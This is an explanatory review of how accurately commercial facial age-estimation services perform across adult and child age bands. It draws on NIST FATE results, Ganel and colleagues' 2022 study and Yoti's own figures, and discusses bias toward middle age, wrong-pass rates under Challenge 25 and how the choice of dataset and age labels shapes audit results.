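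None of the three versions applies rank tests to these estimates, so the benchmark provides no pairwise test of whether any commercial service estimates age less accurately for some age bands than for others. The team could have run one, at least for Amazon, because it had asked the service for every facial attribute, including the age range, and Casual Conversations supplied self-reported ages. A test of absolute errors on the undamaged photographs, with one value per person, would have addressed the question directly.

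## Which age gaps appear among adults?

Most services estimate age least accurately for people over 60. The gap between young and middle-aged adults is smaller, and its direction varies from one service to another. The broadest evidence on publicly available products comes from *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* (Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, 2022), which tested 21 services, websites and phone apps on the same 480 photographs between April 2020 and May 2022.

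The photographs show the same 240 adults as the 2026 study by Ganel and colleagues, but each person appears twice, once with a neutral expression and once smiling. The age bands are young (20–40), middle-aged (40–60) and old (60–80), with 40 women and 40 men in each. The average ages are about 25, 49 and 71, so the young band consists mostly of people in their twenties. Two services, Amazon Rekognition and Facelytics, return an age range, and the researchers used its midpoint. They compared the services' estimates with the guesses of the same 30 students.

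The MAE, averaged over sex, expression and all 21 services, was 5.4 years for young adults, 5.5 for middle-aged adults and 8.9 for old people. The students' errors also rose with age, from 4.8 to 6.5 to 7.2 years, but they rose less than the services' errors between the last two age groups.

Ganel and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the averages of several groups, rather than rank tests. For each photograph, they averaged the absolute errors of all the services, did the same for the students, and treated each photographed person as one observation. Age band had a clear effect on error (F = 68.0, p < 0.001), and accuracy fell significantly more with age for the services than for the students. But the analysis applies to the average of 21 services, not to any one of them, and the paper gives no separate test for each pair of bands.

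### The pull toward middle age

Much of the error for old people comes from guessing too low. On average, the services underestimated the ages of the old group by 6.5 years, overestimated those of the young group by 3.2 years, and underestimated those of the middle-aged group by only 0.3 years. The students showed the same pattern with smaller biases of −3.2 years for the old group, +2.2 years for the young group and −0.2 years for the middle-aged group.

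Statisticians call the tendency to overestimate young adults' ages and underestimate older adults' ages regression to the mean. Suppose that people from 60 to 80 often share a certain set of wrinkles. A model that cannot tell them apart will make the smallest errors on average if it estimates an age near the middle of the range, such as 70, for all of them. Its estimates for the 80-year-olds will then be ten years too low. If the model was trained on many more 60-year-olds than 80-year-olds, the estimate that minimizes the average error is below 70. Similar uncertainty about young faces pushes estimates upward, because more adults are over 20 than under 20.

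A straight line gives a rough description of the pull:

average estimate = m + k × (true age − m)

bias = (1 − k) × (m − true age)

Here m is the age at which the bias is zero, and k is how much the average estimate rises for each year of true age. If k = 1 there is no pull, and if k = 0 everyone receives the same estimate. Between the young and old groups, true age rises by 46.5 years but the services' average estimate rises by only 36.8, so k is about 0.79 and m is about 40. For the students, k is about 0.88. The line is only approximate, since it predicts a bias of −1.8 years for the middle-aged group and the observed bias is −0.3.

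A provider could try to undo the pull toward m by dividing each estimate's distance from m by k. With k at 0.79, this would remove the average bias but also make the estimates for people of the same age scatter about a quarter more widely. Ganel and colleagues (2026) point out that models that estimate age from brain scans show the same bias, and that researchers in that field disagree about whether the usual corrections improve the models or only remove the bias from the error measure.

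The pull explains only part of the pattern. If bias were the only source of error, the middle-aged group would have had by far the smallest MAE, but its MAE was about the same as the young group's. This is partly because biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over 21 services. For example, Face++ overestimated the ages of middle-aged people by 10 years, while a service called Betaface underestimated them by 5.

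Ganel and colleagues also list five services as never returning an age above 69. A service with that limit would underestimate a 78-year-old man's age by at least nine years. One of the five, the app AgeBot, must be on the list by mistake, because its average estimate for old women with neutral expressions was 70.5. The researchers found the same general pattern when they left out all five.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on the same faces

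The average over all the services conceals large differences between them. The table compares three well-known providers, with figures averaged over sex and expression.

| Service | MAE, young | MAE, middle-aged | MAE, old | Bias, young | Bias, middle-aged | Bias, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 4.5 | 3.3 | 7.4 | +3.5 | 0.0 | −6.5 |
| Microsoft Face | 5.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | +4.6 | −0.1 | −7.7 |
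| Face++ | 9.0 | 10.3 | 5.7 | +7.7 | +10.0 | +4.9 |

Amazon and Microsoft followed the usual pattern. Both were most accurate for middle-aged people, and their errors for old people were more than twice as large. Face++ showed the opposite pattern, with the smallest error for old people and the largest for middle-aged people. It overestimated age in every band, but by the least for old people. A customer who chose Face++ for its accuracy with old people would have got errors of nine or ten years for everyone else.

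Smiling made the reversal larger. Face++ estimated young women's age at 30 on average when their faces were neutral and at 41 when the same women smiled. On neutral faces alone, its MAE was 5.3 years for young adults, 7.4 for middle-aged adults and 4.3 for old adults. Old adults still had the smallest error, but it was only one year smaller than the error for young adults.

Smiling also affects which of the two younger groups has the larger error. On neutral photographs, the average MAE over all 21 services was 4.5 years for young adults and 5.0 for middle-aged adults. On smiling photographs, it was 6.4 for young adults and 6.0 for middle-aged adults. Amazon's results also reversed, from 3.2 years for young adults and 3.5 for middle-aged adults on neutral photographs to 5.7 and 3.1 on smiling ones. Ganel and colleagues attribute the effect to wrinkles around the eyes, which add more apparent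 age to a face that otherwise has few.

An age gap can also appear mainly in one sex. Microsoft's error was 5.1 years for young women and 10.3 for old women, but 4.9 for young men and 5.5 for old men. An audit of Microsoft's service that included only men would have found almost no difference between young and old. Across all the services, the MAE for the old group was 10.0 years for women and 7.7 for men.

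### A sign test with services as the unit

A sign test on the published averages compares each pair of age bands by counting how many services have the larger MAE in the older band. Each service counts as one observation. This calculation is new and does not appear in the 2022 paper.

| Pair of bands | Services with a larger error in the older band | p-value | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
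| Old and young | 20 of 21 | 0.00002 | 0.00006 |
| Old and middle-aged | 18 of 21 | 0.0015 | 0.003 |
| Middle-aged and young | 11 of 21 | 1 | 1 |

If age made no difference, the 21 services could produce 2²¹, or 2,097,152, equally likely sequences of results. In 22 of these, at least 20 services have the larger error for old people, and another 22 are equally lopsided in the opposite direction, so p = 44/2,097,152, or about 0.00002. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 3, in either direction, occurs in 3,124 sequences, so p is about 0.0015. Both comparisons with the old group remain significant after Holm's correction for three tests.

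Facelytics had an MAE 5.5 years lower for middle-aged people than for young adults, while Shore, from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, had one 3.5 years higher. The p-value of 1 for these two younger groups means only that neither direction was more common across services, not that each service was equally accurate for both.

This count also ignores the size of each gap. AgeBot's error was 0.2 years larger for old people than for young adults, and Betaface's was 10.5 years larger, but each counts once. The median gap between these two age groups was 2.5 years. One of the three exceptions in the second comparison, an app called How Old Do I Look, had nearly equal errors for old people (6.97 years) and middle-aged people (7.00 years).

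The 21 entries are also not independent, which is a more serious problem. Two are Microsoft products, and two come from Neurotechnology. Another app, Estimate My Age, probably used Microsoft's software, because its average estimates are within 0.6 years of Microsoft Face's for every combination of age band, sex and expression. Averaging the three Microsoft-like entries together, and the two Neurotechnology entries together, leaves 18 observations. The error is then larger for old people than for young adults in 17 of the 18 (p = 0.0001), and larger than for middle-aged people in 15 of the 18 (p = 0.0075, or 0.015 after Holm's correction). The conclusions hold, but the evidence is weaker. Other services may also share training photographs or code without any visible sign of it.

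The test's other limitation is that all the results depend on the same 80 old people. If these people happened to look young for their age, nearly every service would underestimate their ages, and the count could still be 20 out of 21. Adding more services would not rule this out, because that requires photographs of other old people.

### Do newer algorithms have the same gap?

The 2022 results describe software that is now at least four years old, and Microsoft no longer offers age estimation on general sale. Ganel and colleagues say in their 2026 study that their earlier results are probably out of date. The 2026 study found that newer open-source models also make their largest errors on old faces.

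The August 2025 update of the NIST report, by Hanaoka and colleagues, has the best recent figures for commercial developers. It gives MAEs for 33 prototype algorithms in three adult age bands. The table shows the most recent entry from each of seven companies, tested on photographs from US immigration offices. Each figure is the average of the MAEs for women and men.

| Developer | 18–30 | 31–50 | 51–80 |
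|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.10 |
| Yoti | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.25 |
| Regula | 2.45 | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| Idemia | 2.90 | 3.15 | 3.60 |
| Innovatrics | 2.40 | 3.90 | 4.40 |
| Neurotechnology | 3.50 | 6.95 | 8.05 |
| Youverse | 3.50 | 6.05 | 11.00 |

The gap between the youngest and oldest bands ranges from zero for Incode to 7.5 years for Youverse, even though both companies submitted their algorithms in 2025. Innovatrics is the most accurate of the seven for people aged 18 to 30 but fifth for people over 50. Buyers therefore can't tell from results for young adults alone how well a product works for old people.

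The same sign test also works on the latest entry from each of the 20 developers, two of which are universities. The error was larger at 51–80 than at 18–30 for 18 developers (p = 0.0004), and larger at 51–80 than at 31–50 for 19 (p = 0.00004). It was larger at 31–50 than at 18–30 for 15 developers, smaller for three and tied for two (p = 0.0075, excluding ties). All three differences remain significant after Holm's correction. Because NIST found a gap for older people with far more photographs, the one in the 2022 study is unlikely to be due to chance in the 80 faces in that age band.

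The difference between the two younger age bands is new. Smiles may explain part of the change, since people probably smile less in official portraits, and the 2022 study also found slightly larger errors for middle-aged people on neutral faces. The two studies also use different age bands, and NIST's photographs show people born in many countries, while the 2022 study used only white faces.

New versions do not always reduce the gap. On the same photographs, Dermalog's MAE for people aged 51–80 rose from 5.2 years with its 2023 algorithm to 6.4 with its 2025 one, while its error for people aged 18–30 hardly changed. Yoti's errors fell in all three age bands between its 2023 and 2025 algorithms. NIST's earlier evaluation, in 2014, also found that accuracy varied with age for most algorithms, with most having their largest MAE for people aged 56 to 99.

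Published summaries from 2025 and 2026 often leave out older people. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, compares algorithms' mean absolute errors by country of birth, but only for ages 14 to 30. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, on the May 2026 results, describes falling errors among the newest algorithms and breaks down results by sex and region of birth, but not by adult age band. Overall errors can fall whether the gap between adult age groups narrows, stays the same or grows.

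### Where does old age begin?

A band such as 51–80 contains people whose ages are easy to estimate along with others whose ages are very hard to estimate. In the original 2024 report, Hanaoka and colleagues also give the MAE for each year of age, using visa photographs taken in Mexico. These are the results at five ages for four of the algorithms:

| True age | Photographs | Incode | Yoti | ROC | Neurotechnology |
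|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 139,920 | 3.44 | 3.69 | 4.28 | 3.35 |
| 45 | 77,502 | 3.54 | 3.85 | 4.27 | 5.95 |
| 65 | 34,834 | 2.57 | 2.81 | 3.54 | 5.64 |
| 75 | 13,197 | 4.15 | 6.09 | 4.35 | 11.39 |
| 85 | 2,206 | 7.17 | 13.07 | 7.88 | 19.29 |

Incode, Yoti and ROC were more accurate for 65-year-olds than for 25-year-olds. Their errors grew quickly beyond age 65, and Yoti's more than quadrupled between 65 and 85. The same algorithm can therefore appear better, equally good or much worse for old people, depending on where an auditor starts the oldest age band.

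Yoti's average error was 3.1 years for people in their sixties and 5.4 years for people in their seventies. Combining the two groups hides this gap. The average error was about 3.7 years for people aged 60 to 79, close to the 3.8 years for people aged 20 to 39, because 71% of the photographs in the older band are of people in their sixties.

Neurotechnology's estimates seem to have an upper limit. Almost none of its estimates for people aged 72 and over came within three years of the true age, so they can hardly ever have been above 69. This matches the limit that Ganel and colleagues found in two of the company's products. For people well above such a limit, the error grows with nearly every additional year of age, even when the photograph is clear.

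## How do errors change from childhood to early adulthood?

Errors, measured in years, are smallest for babies and usually grow through childhood. From the early teens to the mid-twenties, they keep growing for some algorithms and shrink for others. The main evidence is the 2024 NIST report, in which Hanaoka and colleagues tested six prototype algorithms on about eleven million official photographs and reported results for each year of age. The prototypes came from Dermalog, Incode, Neurotechnology, ROC, Unissey and Yoti, and NIST found that none clearly outperformed the others.

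Results for children under 14 come only from the Mexican visa photographs, because the immigration-office and border photographs start at age 14 and the police photographs at 18. In April 2025 Hanaoka expected to add a worldwide collection covering all ages later that year, but the May 2026 update of NIST's report card on one algorithm still lists only the original four collections (NIST, 2026).

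### From birth to the twenties

On the visa photographs, Incode's MAE rises from 0.34 years for babies under one to 2.69 at 17, and keeps rising into the twenties. This is probably because a year of growth changes a small child's face much more than a year of ageing changes an adult's. The error for babies, about four months, is still large, since guessing six months for every baby would give an average error of about three months. As a share of average age, Incode's error falls from about two-thirds for babies to about 15% for 17-year-olds.

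Neurotechnology's errors follow a different curve. Its MAE peaks at 5.34 years at age 14, falls to 2.88 at 22 and rises again to about 6 at 40. The signed errors help to explain this. For the immigration-office photographs, Hanaoka and colleagues give them separately for women and men from six regions of birth. This table shows the average of the 12 groups, with equal weight for each:

| True age | Neurotechnology | ROC | Yoti |
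|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +1.4 |
| 17 | +5.6 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| 20 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| 24 | +1.5 | +2.3 | +3.1 |
| 30 | −1.8 | +1.3 | +2.7 |

Neurotechnology's algorithm overestimates the ages of 14-year-olds by almost six years and underestimates those of 40-year-olds by more than five. Its average bias is close to zero at 26 or 27. On the visa photographs, the bias probably reaches zero a few years earlier, which would explain the low MAE at 22. Yoti's overestimates grow between 14 and 24, while ROC's shrink.

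These averages include some very large errors. Neurotechnology's algorithm overestimated the ages of 14-year-old boys born in West Africa by an average of 11.1 years, placing them at about 25.

Putting everyone from 13 to 24 in one age band would hide most of these changes. Within that band, Incode's algorithm becomes less accurate with age and Neurotechnology's becomes more accurate. For 18- to 24-year-olds, Neurotechnology is slightly more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 3.2 years on the visa photographs compared with Incode's 3.5. But Neurotechnology's error at 14 is about twice Incode's error at 17.

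The band's MAE would also change if the auditor found more 14-year-olds and fewer 22-year-olds, without any change in the software.

### Wrong passes under Challenge 25

Most English supermarkets have a "Challenge 25" or "Think 25" policy, under which staff ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove their age, and many pubs use 21 instead (Yoti, 2025). Software applies the same rule to estimated ages. The next table gives ROC's results on the immigration-office photographs, again averaged over the 12 groups. The last column shows the effect of raising the challenge age to 28.

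| True age | Average signed error | Wrong-pass rate at 25 | Wrong-pass rate at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +4.4 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 15 | +4.3 | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| 16 | +4.2 | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| 17 | +3.8 | 10.3% | 2.3% |

ROC's average overestimate is slightly smaller at 17 than at 14, but its wrong-pass rate is five times as high at 17. With a challenge age of 25, a 17-year-old passes if the software overestimates their age by about eight years, compared with about eleven for a 14-year-old. An audit could therefore find that a service is more accurate for 17-year-olds but wrongly passes far more of them than 14-year-olds. Where the legal age is 21, as for alcohol in most of the United States, a challenge age of 25 gives even less protection. ROC's algorithm put 29.5% of 20-year-olds at 25 or over.

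The rates also differ by sex. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, Yoti's 2023 algorithm wrongly passed 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys, while Neurotechnology's wrongly passed more boys (24.8%) than girls (17.8%). A single rate for "under-18s" therefore depends on the mix of ages and sexes in the test sample.

Hanaoka and colleagues deal with the mix of ages by weighting each age by how likely people of that age are to try to get past the check. They assume, as an illustration, that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. Those figures correspond to

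share who would try at age a = 0.6 × e^(a − 17)

However, the formula printed in the NIST report makes the share fall with age instead of rise, and the published results appear to contain the same mistake. Applying the reversed weights to the rates for ages 14 to 17 reproduces the published weighted rates for all six algorithms, including 3.0% for ROC, 2.9% for Yoti and 1.2% for Incode. The reversed weights give 14-year-olds 64% of the total weight and 17-year-olds only 3%.

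With the weights the team describes, the rates would be roughly three times as high, at about 8.5% for ROC, 9.0% for Yoti and 3.9% for Incode, and ROC would move ahead of Yoti. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, also reports that the ranking of algorithms changes with how ages are weighted.

All these rates are for a single photograph. NIST does not test live sessions, in which a refused teenager could change pose and try again. It also does not measure the effect of cosmetics or disguises. If a 17-year-old had a 10% chance of passing on each of three independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once would be 27%. Real attempts are not independent, because the face is the same each time, so the increase would probably be smaller.

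### The 2025 and 2026 updates

The evaluation remains open, and NIST accepts a new algorithm from each developer at most once every four months. The submitted algorithms are still prototypes and may differ from the services on sale. The table compares wrong-pass rates at a challenge age of 25 for the 2023 algorithms and the same developers' latest entries in the August 2025 update from Hanaoka and colleagues. It also includes two developers that joined later.

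| Developer | 2023 algorithm, age 14 | 2023 algorithm, age 17 | Latest by August 2025, age 14 | Latest by August 2025, age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology | 20.0% | 35.3% | 5.8% | 16.9% |
| Dermalog | 3.9% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Yoti | 1.8% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| ROC | 2.0% | 10.3% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| Incode | 0.8% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Regula | – | – | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Idemia | – | – | 0.1% | 1.9% |

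Of the 33 algorithms in the update, Idemia's wrongly passed the smallest share of 17-year-olds and Hangzhuo AIlu's the largest, 52.2%. Every algorithm wrongly passed more 17-year-olds than 14-year-olds, and the ratio grew for some algorithms that had improved. ROC's rate at age 17 was five times its rate at age 14 in 2023 and 17 times in the update, because its algorithm had almost stopped wrongly passing 14-year-olds.

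Dermalog's second algorithm was slightly worse than its first at both ages, but its next one was far better. Biometric Update reports that in May 2026 Dermalog had the lowest wrong-pass rate under Challenge 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. This is probably the rate for 17-year-olds on the immigration-office photographs, since the headline rates from 2024 were for that group. If so, Dermalog cut its rate from 15.2% to about a ninth of that, though the margin of error is too wide to show that it has overtaken Idemia. An audit of one version of a product can therefore go out of date within months. NIST last updated its results on 29 July 2026, according to Rijo.

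NIST also reports on ages 13 to 16 as a separate category, "Child Online Safety". Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that in May 2024 the MAE for this group ranged from 2.495 years for Yoti to 5.188 for Neurotechnology. Yoti's next version had an MAE of 1.88 years for the group in October 2024. On the same visa photographs, that version's MAE was 2.63 years at age 18 and 3.1 for ages 18 to 24, so its errors were larger for young adults than for younger teenagers, as Incode's were.

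The lead at 13 to 16 has since changed. Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* reports that two Yoti algorithms were ahead of Regula's in August 2025. ROC (2026) says its February 2026 submission had the lowest MAE for this group in NIST's results.

An average error of less than two years is still too large to separate children who are close in age. If errors were normally distributed, with no bias and an MAE of 1.88 years, a random 16-year-old would get a higher estimate than a random 14-year-old only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The UK regulator Ofcom, quoted by Rijo, similarly says that current methods distinguish adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Ofcom adds that facial age estimation is less accurate at younger ages. That is true of Neurotechnology's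 2023 algorithm if 14-year-olds are compared with people in their early twenties, but NIST's results for Incode and Yoti show smaller errors for teenagers than for young adults.

The difficulty also appears in results for a check that admits only 13- to 16-year-olds, such as one for a teenagers' chat room. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that Yoti's October 2024 version had a true positive rate of 57% for ages 13 to 16, the best at the time, and a wrong-pass rate of 8.3% for ages 8 to 12. The true positive rate appears to be the share of estimates that fell within the permitted range. If so, the check would have turned away 43% of the teenagers it was meant to admit.

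Some recent figures for young adults are lower than any of these. Yoti's fourth algorithm had an MAE of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. But the test used police photographs with high facial resolution, so the result does not show that the algorithm is more accurate for young men than for teenagers.

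### Yoti's own figures

Yoti publishes its own results for each year of age from 6 to 70. In July 2025 Yoti reported these averages:

| Age band | MAE in Yoti's own tests (years) |
|---|---|
| 6–12 | 1.3 |
| 13–17 | 1.1 |
| 18–24 | 2.1 |
| 25–70 | 2.7 |

Yoti's error is slightly smaller for teenagers than for younger children, whereas Incode's error in the NIST tests grew over childhood. One possible reason for Yoti's pattern is that it had fewer training photographs of younger children, since it started reporting results for ages 6 to 12 only in 2021. Yoti's error also varies by sex and skin tone within an age band. For ages 13 to 17, the MAE was 0.8 years for boys with the lightest skin and 1.5 years for girls with the darkest.

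Yoti reports far lower wrong-pass rates than NIST measured. With a challenge age of 25, its reported rate is 0.1% for ages 13 to 17. The Yoti algorithm that NIST added in July 2025 averaged 3.3% over ages 14 to 17 on the immigration-office photographs. Yoti's figure includes 13-year-olds, who are the easiest to refuse, but that explains only a little of the difference.

Yoti attributes the gap mainly to the photographs. It trained the model mostly on selfies and tests it on closely cropped phone pictures of 720 by 800 pixels, while NIST's immigration-office pictures are 300 by 300. A test by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, supports this explanation. The test used phone photographs and measured an MAE of 1.1 years for 18-year-olds with the September 2024 model, compared with Yoti's own figure of 1.2 and NIST's 2.63 on visa photographs.

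Yoti's roughly 120,000 test photographs came from users of its app, which also supplied training photographs. The model may be less accurate for people who differ from those users, or with cameras that Yoti does not control. The choice of figures affects the challenge age an operator sets. In Yoti's comparison with NIST's results, keeping the wrong-pass rate for 17-year-olds to 1% required a challenge age of 23 on Yoti's photographs and 32 on the immigration-office photographs.

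### Amazon and Microsoft in 2020

NIST's August 2025 update doesn't include Amazon or Microsoft, so the evidence on how well their services estimate children's ages is older. In *Assessing the Influencing Factors on the Accuracy of Underage Facial Age Estimation* (2020), Anda, Becker and colleagues tested both services on VisAGe, a collection with more than 21,800 underage subjects. Microsoft's mean absolute error was 2.082 years and Amazon's was 4.075.

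The comparison may favour Microsoft because the researchers built VisAGe using Microsoft's age and gender estimates, followed by human checks. If they were more likely to drop photographs on which Microsoft's estimate disagreed with the recorded age, they removed some of its largest errors before the test. Microsoft later withdrew age estimation, so its result is mainly of historical interest.

Anda and colleagues also looked for features of the photographs that went with larger errors. They found no strong correlations when Microsoft's error was under five years. Among errors above five years, the strongest correlations were for one-year-olds, for whom the error tended to be larger when Microsoft's software detected a moustache, a beard or sideburns. The researchers suggest that the software mistook food around the mouth for facial hair.

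This finding may rest on very few photographs. Moustache, beard, sideburns, underexposure and medium noise all have the same correlation with the error, 0.81, and a single dark, grainy photograph of a messy baby could produce that pattern. The study also checked dozens of features at each age, and with so few large errors, some strong correlations would probably appear by chance. The correlation of 0.78 between swimming goggles and larger errors for nine-year-olds could be another example.

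## Why do results vary by provider and dataset?

The measured accuracy gap between age groups depends on the photographs as well as the software. In 2024, Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST tested the same six algorithms on several collections of official photographs. The table shows how many years larger each algorithm's MAE was for people aged 51–80 than for people aged 18–30, with women and men weighted equally.

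| Algorithm | Police photographs | Immigration-office photographs | Border photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| Incode | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Neurotechnology | 2.60 | 4.45 | 5.20 |
| ROC | 1.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Unissey | 1.70 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Yoti | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

Differences within a column come from the software, since the photographs are the same, and differences within a row come from the test, since the software is the same. Both kinds of difference are large. ROC has a larger gap than Dermalog on police photographs, but Dermalog's gap is more than three times ROC's on immigration-office photographs. A gap can also close because accuracy gets worse. Incode's disappears on border photographs because its error rises by about a year and a half for young adults and by only half as much for older people.

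### One algorithm on different photographs

The effect is easiest to see in a narrow age band. For people aged 18 to 24, ROC's MAE was 2.3 years on police photographs and 4.0 on border photographs, and Yoti's was 2.7 and 5.1. Neurotechnology's (3.6 and 3.4) and Unissey's (3.5 and 3.4) hardly changed. ROC was therefore the most accurate of the six on police photographs but less accurate than Neurotechnology and Unissey on border photographs. Idemia's later entry was also stable. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* gives its average error in October 2024 as 2.759 years on immigration-office photographs and 2.746 on border photographs.

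The most obvious explanation is that image quality differs between datasets, but so do the people photographed and the precision of their recorded ages. Border officers photograph travellers under time pressure with a cheap webcam, so heads are often turned and a bright background can leave the face dark. The eyes are on average 38 pixels apart in the border photographs, compared with 69 in the visa photographs. The police photographs show people arrested in the United States, 72% of them men, while the border photographs show travellers from around the world. The police collection records only the year of birth, so a recorded age can be wrong by up to a year.

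Image resolution affects accuracy, but by very different amounts in different datasets. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) trained and tested the same type of neural network on images of three sizes. On CLAP2016, a small collection of varied photographs, the MAE was 11.34 years at 64 by 64 pixels, 5.90 at 128 by 128 and 4.49 at 256 by 256. On AFAD, a collection of mainly Asian faces, it fell only from 3.36 to 3.14 years over the same range. The experiment did not compare age bands, so it is still a guess that low resolution reduces accuracy most for old people, for example by blurring fine wrinkles.

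### Two photographs of the same person

To separate the pictures from the people, Hanaoka and colleagues found travellers who also appeared in the immigration-office collection. They used people aged 14 to 36 whose two photographs were at most two years apart, and calculated for each person

change = (estimated age − true age) at the border − (estimated age − true age) in the office

Suppose an algorithm estimates a man's age as 23 in an office photograph taken when he was 20, and as 27 in a border photograph taken when he was 21. His signed error, the estimate minus his true age, rises from +3 to +6 years. The year between the photographs does not contribute to this increase because each error uses his age at the time.

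The team reported the median change for women and men from six regions of birth. Dermalog's was positive in all 12 groups, ranging from 0.7 to 4.6 years. Unissey's was negative in all 12, ranging from −1.3 to −2.8 years, and Neurotechnology's never exceeded a year in either direction. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences between the two populations cannot explain these changes. The photographs must be responsible, and they affect Dermalog's and Unissey's algorithms in opposite ways.

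The NIST report describes a positive change in estimated age as a larger error, which is true only if the algorithm already overestimates the person's age. If it underestimates by four years, a change of +3 reduces the error to one year. The same shift can therefore reduce error in one age band and increase it in another. Unissey's estimates are about two years lower for border photographs than for office photographs. Its MAE is also lower for people aged 18 to 24, whose ages it probably overestimates, but much higher for people over 50. If older people's estimates drop similarly, this would explain why Unissey's error gap between age groups nearly doubles. The paired photographs include nobody over 36, so they cannot show whether this happens.

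The results also do not show which feature of border photographs causes the errors, because the team did not relate errors to measurements of sharpness, exposure or head angle. The team did compare 16,677 pairs of border photographs of 9,181 people with and without glasses. Dermalog and Incode gave higher estimates when people wore glasses, and ROC gave lower ones. Glasses will therefore raise Dermalog's and Incode's average estimates more, and lower ROC's more, in age bands where more people wear them.

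### Who is in each band, and who is smiling

Results also depend on the mix of women and men in each age band. In the 2022 study, Microsoft's accuracy varied with age mainly among women, but on the police photographs Yoti's varies only among men, whose MAE rises from 2.4 years at ages 18–30 to 3.7 at 51–80. Women's MAE is almost the same in both bands, at 3.8 and 3.7 years.

The paired photographs used by Ganel and colleagues show that expression has a similar effect. Averaged over their 21 services, smiling added 2.4 years to the estimated ages of young adults and took about 1.2 years off those of old people. It increased the absolute error in both groups. Their published averages show how much this could distort an audit:

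| Young adults | Old people | Gap in MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 3.7 years |
| Smiling | Smiling | 3.2 years |
| Smiling | Neutral | 1.7 years |
| Neutral | Smiling | 5.1 years |

With the same people and the same software, an auditor who used holiday snaps for the young faces and identity card photos for the old ones would find an accuracy gap between the age groups a third as large as one who used identity card photos for the young and holiday snaps for the old.

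### Where the ages come from

Mistakes in a dataset's record of true age also make test results less reliable. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (Park, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the documentation of 92 public collections of face photographs. Only 24 gave any information about age. In 58% of these, age was recorded when people were photographed in person. In 21% it was worked out from other records, such as a celebrity's date of birth and a film's release date, and in 13% someone judged it from the picture. Ages based on release dates are slightly too high, because a film comes out some time after the actors were filmed.

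The four collections in the face-detection benchmark by Dooley and colleagues show how much practice varies:

| Collection | Source of the age label | Form of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Adience | An outside annotator | One of eight bands |
| UTKFace | An algorithm, then human checkers | Age in years |
| Casual Conversations | The people in the videos | Self-reported age |
| MIAP | Annotators' impressions | Young, middle, older or unknown |

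Labels based on appearance can hide a difference in accuracy between age groups. If a service estimates that a 66-year-old woman who looks 58 is 58, a dataset with her real age would show an eight-year error in the oldest band. An Adience annotator would probably have placed her in the 46–59 band, where the same estimate counts as correct. The oldest band therefore loses people who look young for their age, whose ages a service is most likely to underestimate. UTKFace could also hide errors if its labelling algorithm guessed too low for old people and the checkers corrected only obvious mistakes, because a service with the same fault would then appear accurate. The size of both effects is unknown.

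Annotators may also judge women and men differently. Park and colleagues cite a study in which crowd workers were more likely to label men's faces "young" and women's faces "old".

### Too few old faces in training?

The most common explanation for large errors on old people is that developers trained the software on too few of them. Of the 92 public datasets Park and colleagues examined, only five explicitly included anyone over 65, and one included anyone over 85. A quarter of the datasets with age information had recruited university undergraduates. Park and colleagues did not test whether this shortage of old people makes software less accurate, and companies often train on private photographs that outsiders can't count. Ganel and colleagues suggest this cause for the 21 services only as a possibility.

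Experiments on open models make it more plausible that training data explains some of the variation between providers. Paplhám and Franc trained one type of network on several photo collections in turn and tested each version on the others. The version trained on MORPH, a collection of police-style photographs, had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 2.81 years on other people from MORPH and 8.97 years on UTKFace. The version trained on UTKFace had an MAE of 4.38 years on UTKFace. The network's design was the same, so the choice of training photographs alone roughly doubled the error on UTKFace.

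The results on FG-NET, a collection with many young children, bear more directly on age. The MAE was 4.78 years for the version trained on UTKFace (ages 0 to 116), 9.45 for the one trained on MORPH (16 and up), and 17.45 for the one trained on CACD (14 to 62). All three were first trained on another collection that included children, but this did not make up for the lack of children in the later training data. The collections differ in more than age, so age range may not explain the whole difference. A decisive experiment would be to retrain one model with extra old faces, changing nothing else, and check whether the gap shrank.

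More data might not remove the gap entirely. People of the same age look less alike as they grow older, because of genes, sun and habits, and the students in the 2022 study were also less accurate on old faces. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that developers may also concentrate on younger people for commercial reasons, since most age checks concern them.

### Limits on the output, and silent updates

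Some of the error for old people has a simpler cause, which is that five of the 21 services in the 2022 study reportedly never returned an age above 69. An otherwise perfect service with this limit would have no error for young adults but an MAE of about three years for people spread evenly between ages 60 and 80. The limit does not account for the whole gap, because the average difference in MAE between young and old adults is 3.4 years for all 21 services and still 2.6 years without those five.

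Ganel and colleagues scored the age ranges from Amazon Rekognition and Facelytics by their midpoints. This may also contribute to differences between providers, but how much it affects either service's age gap is unknown.

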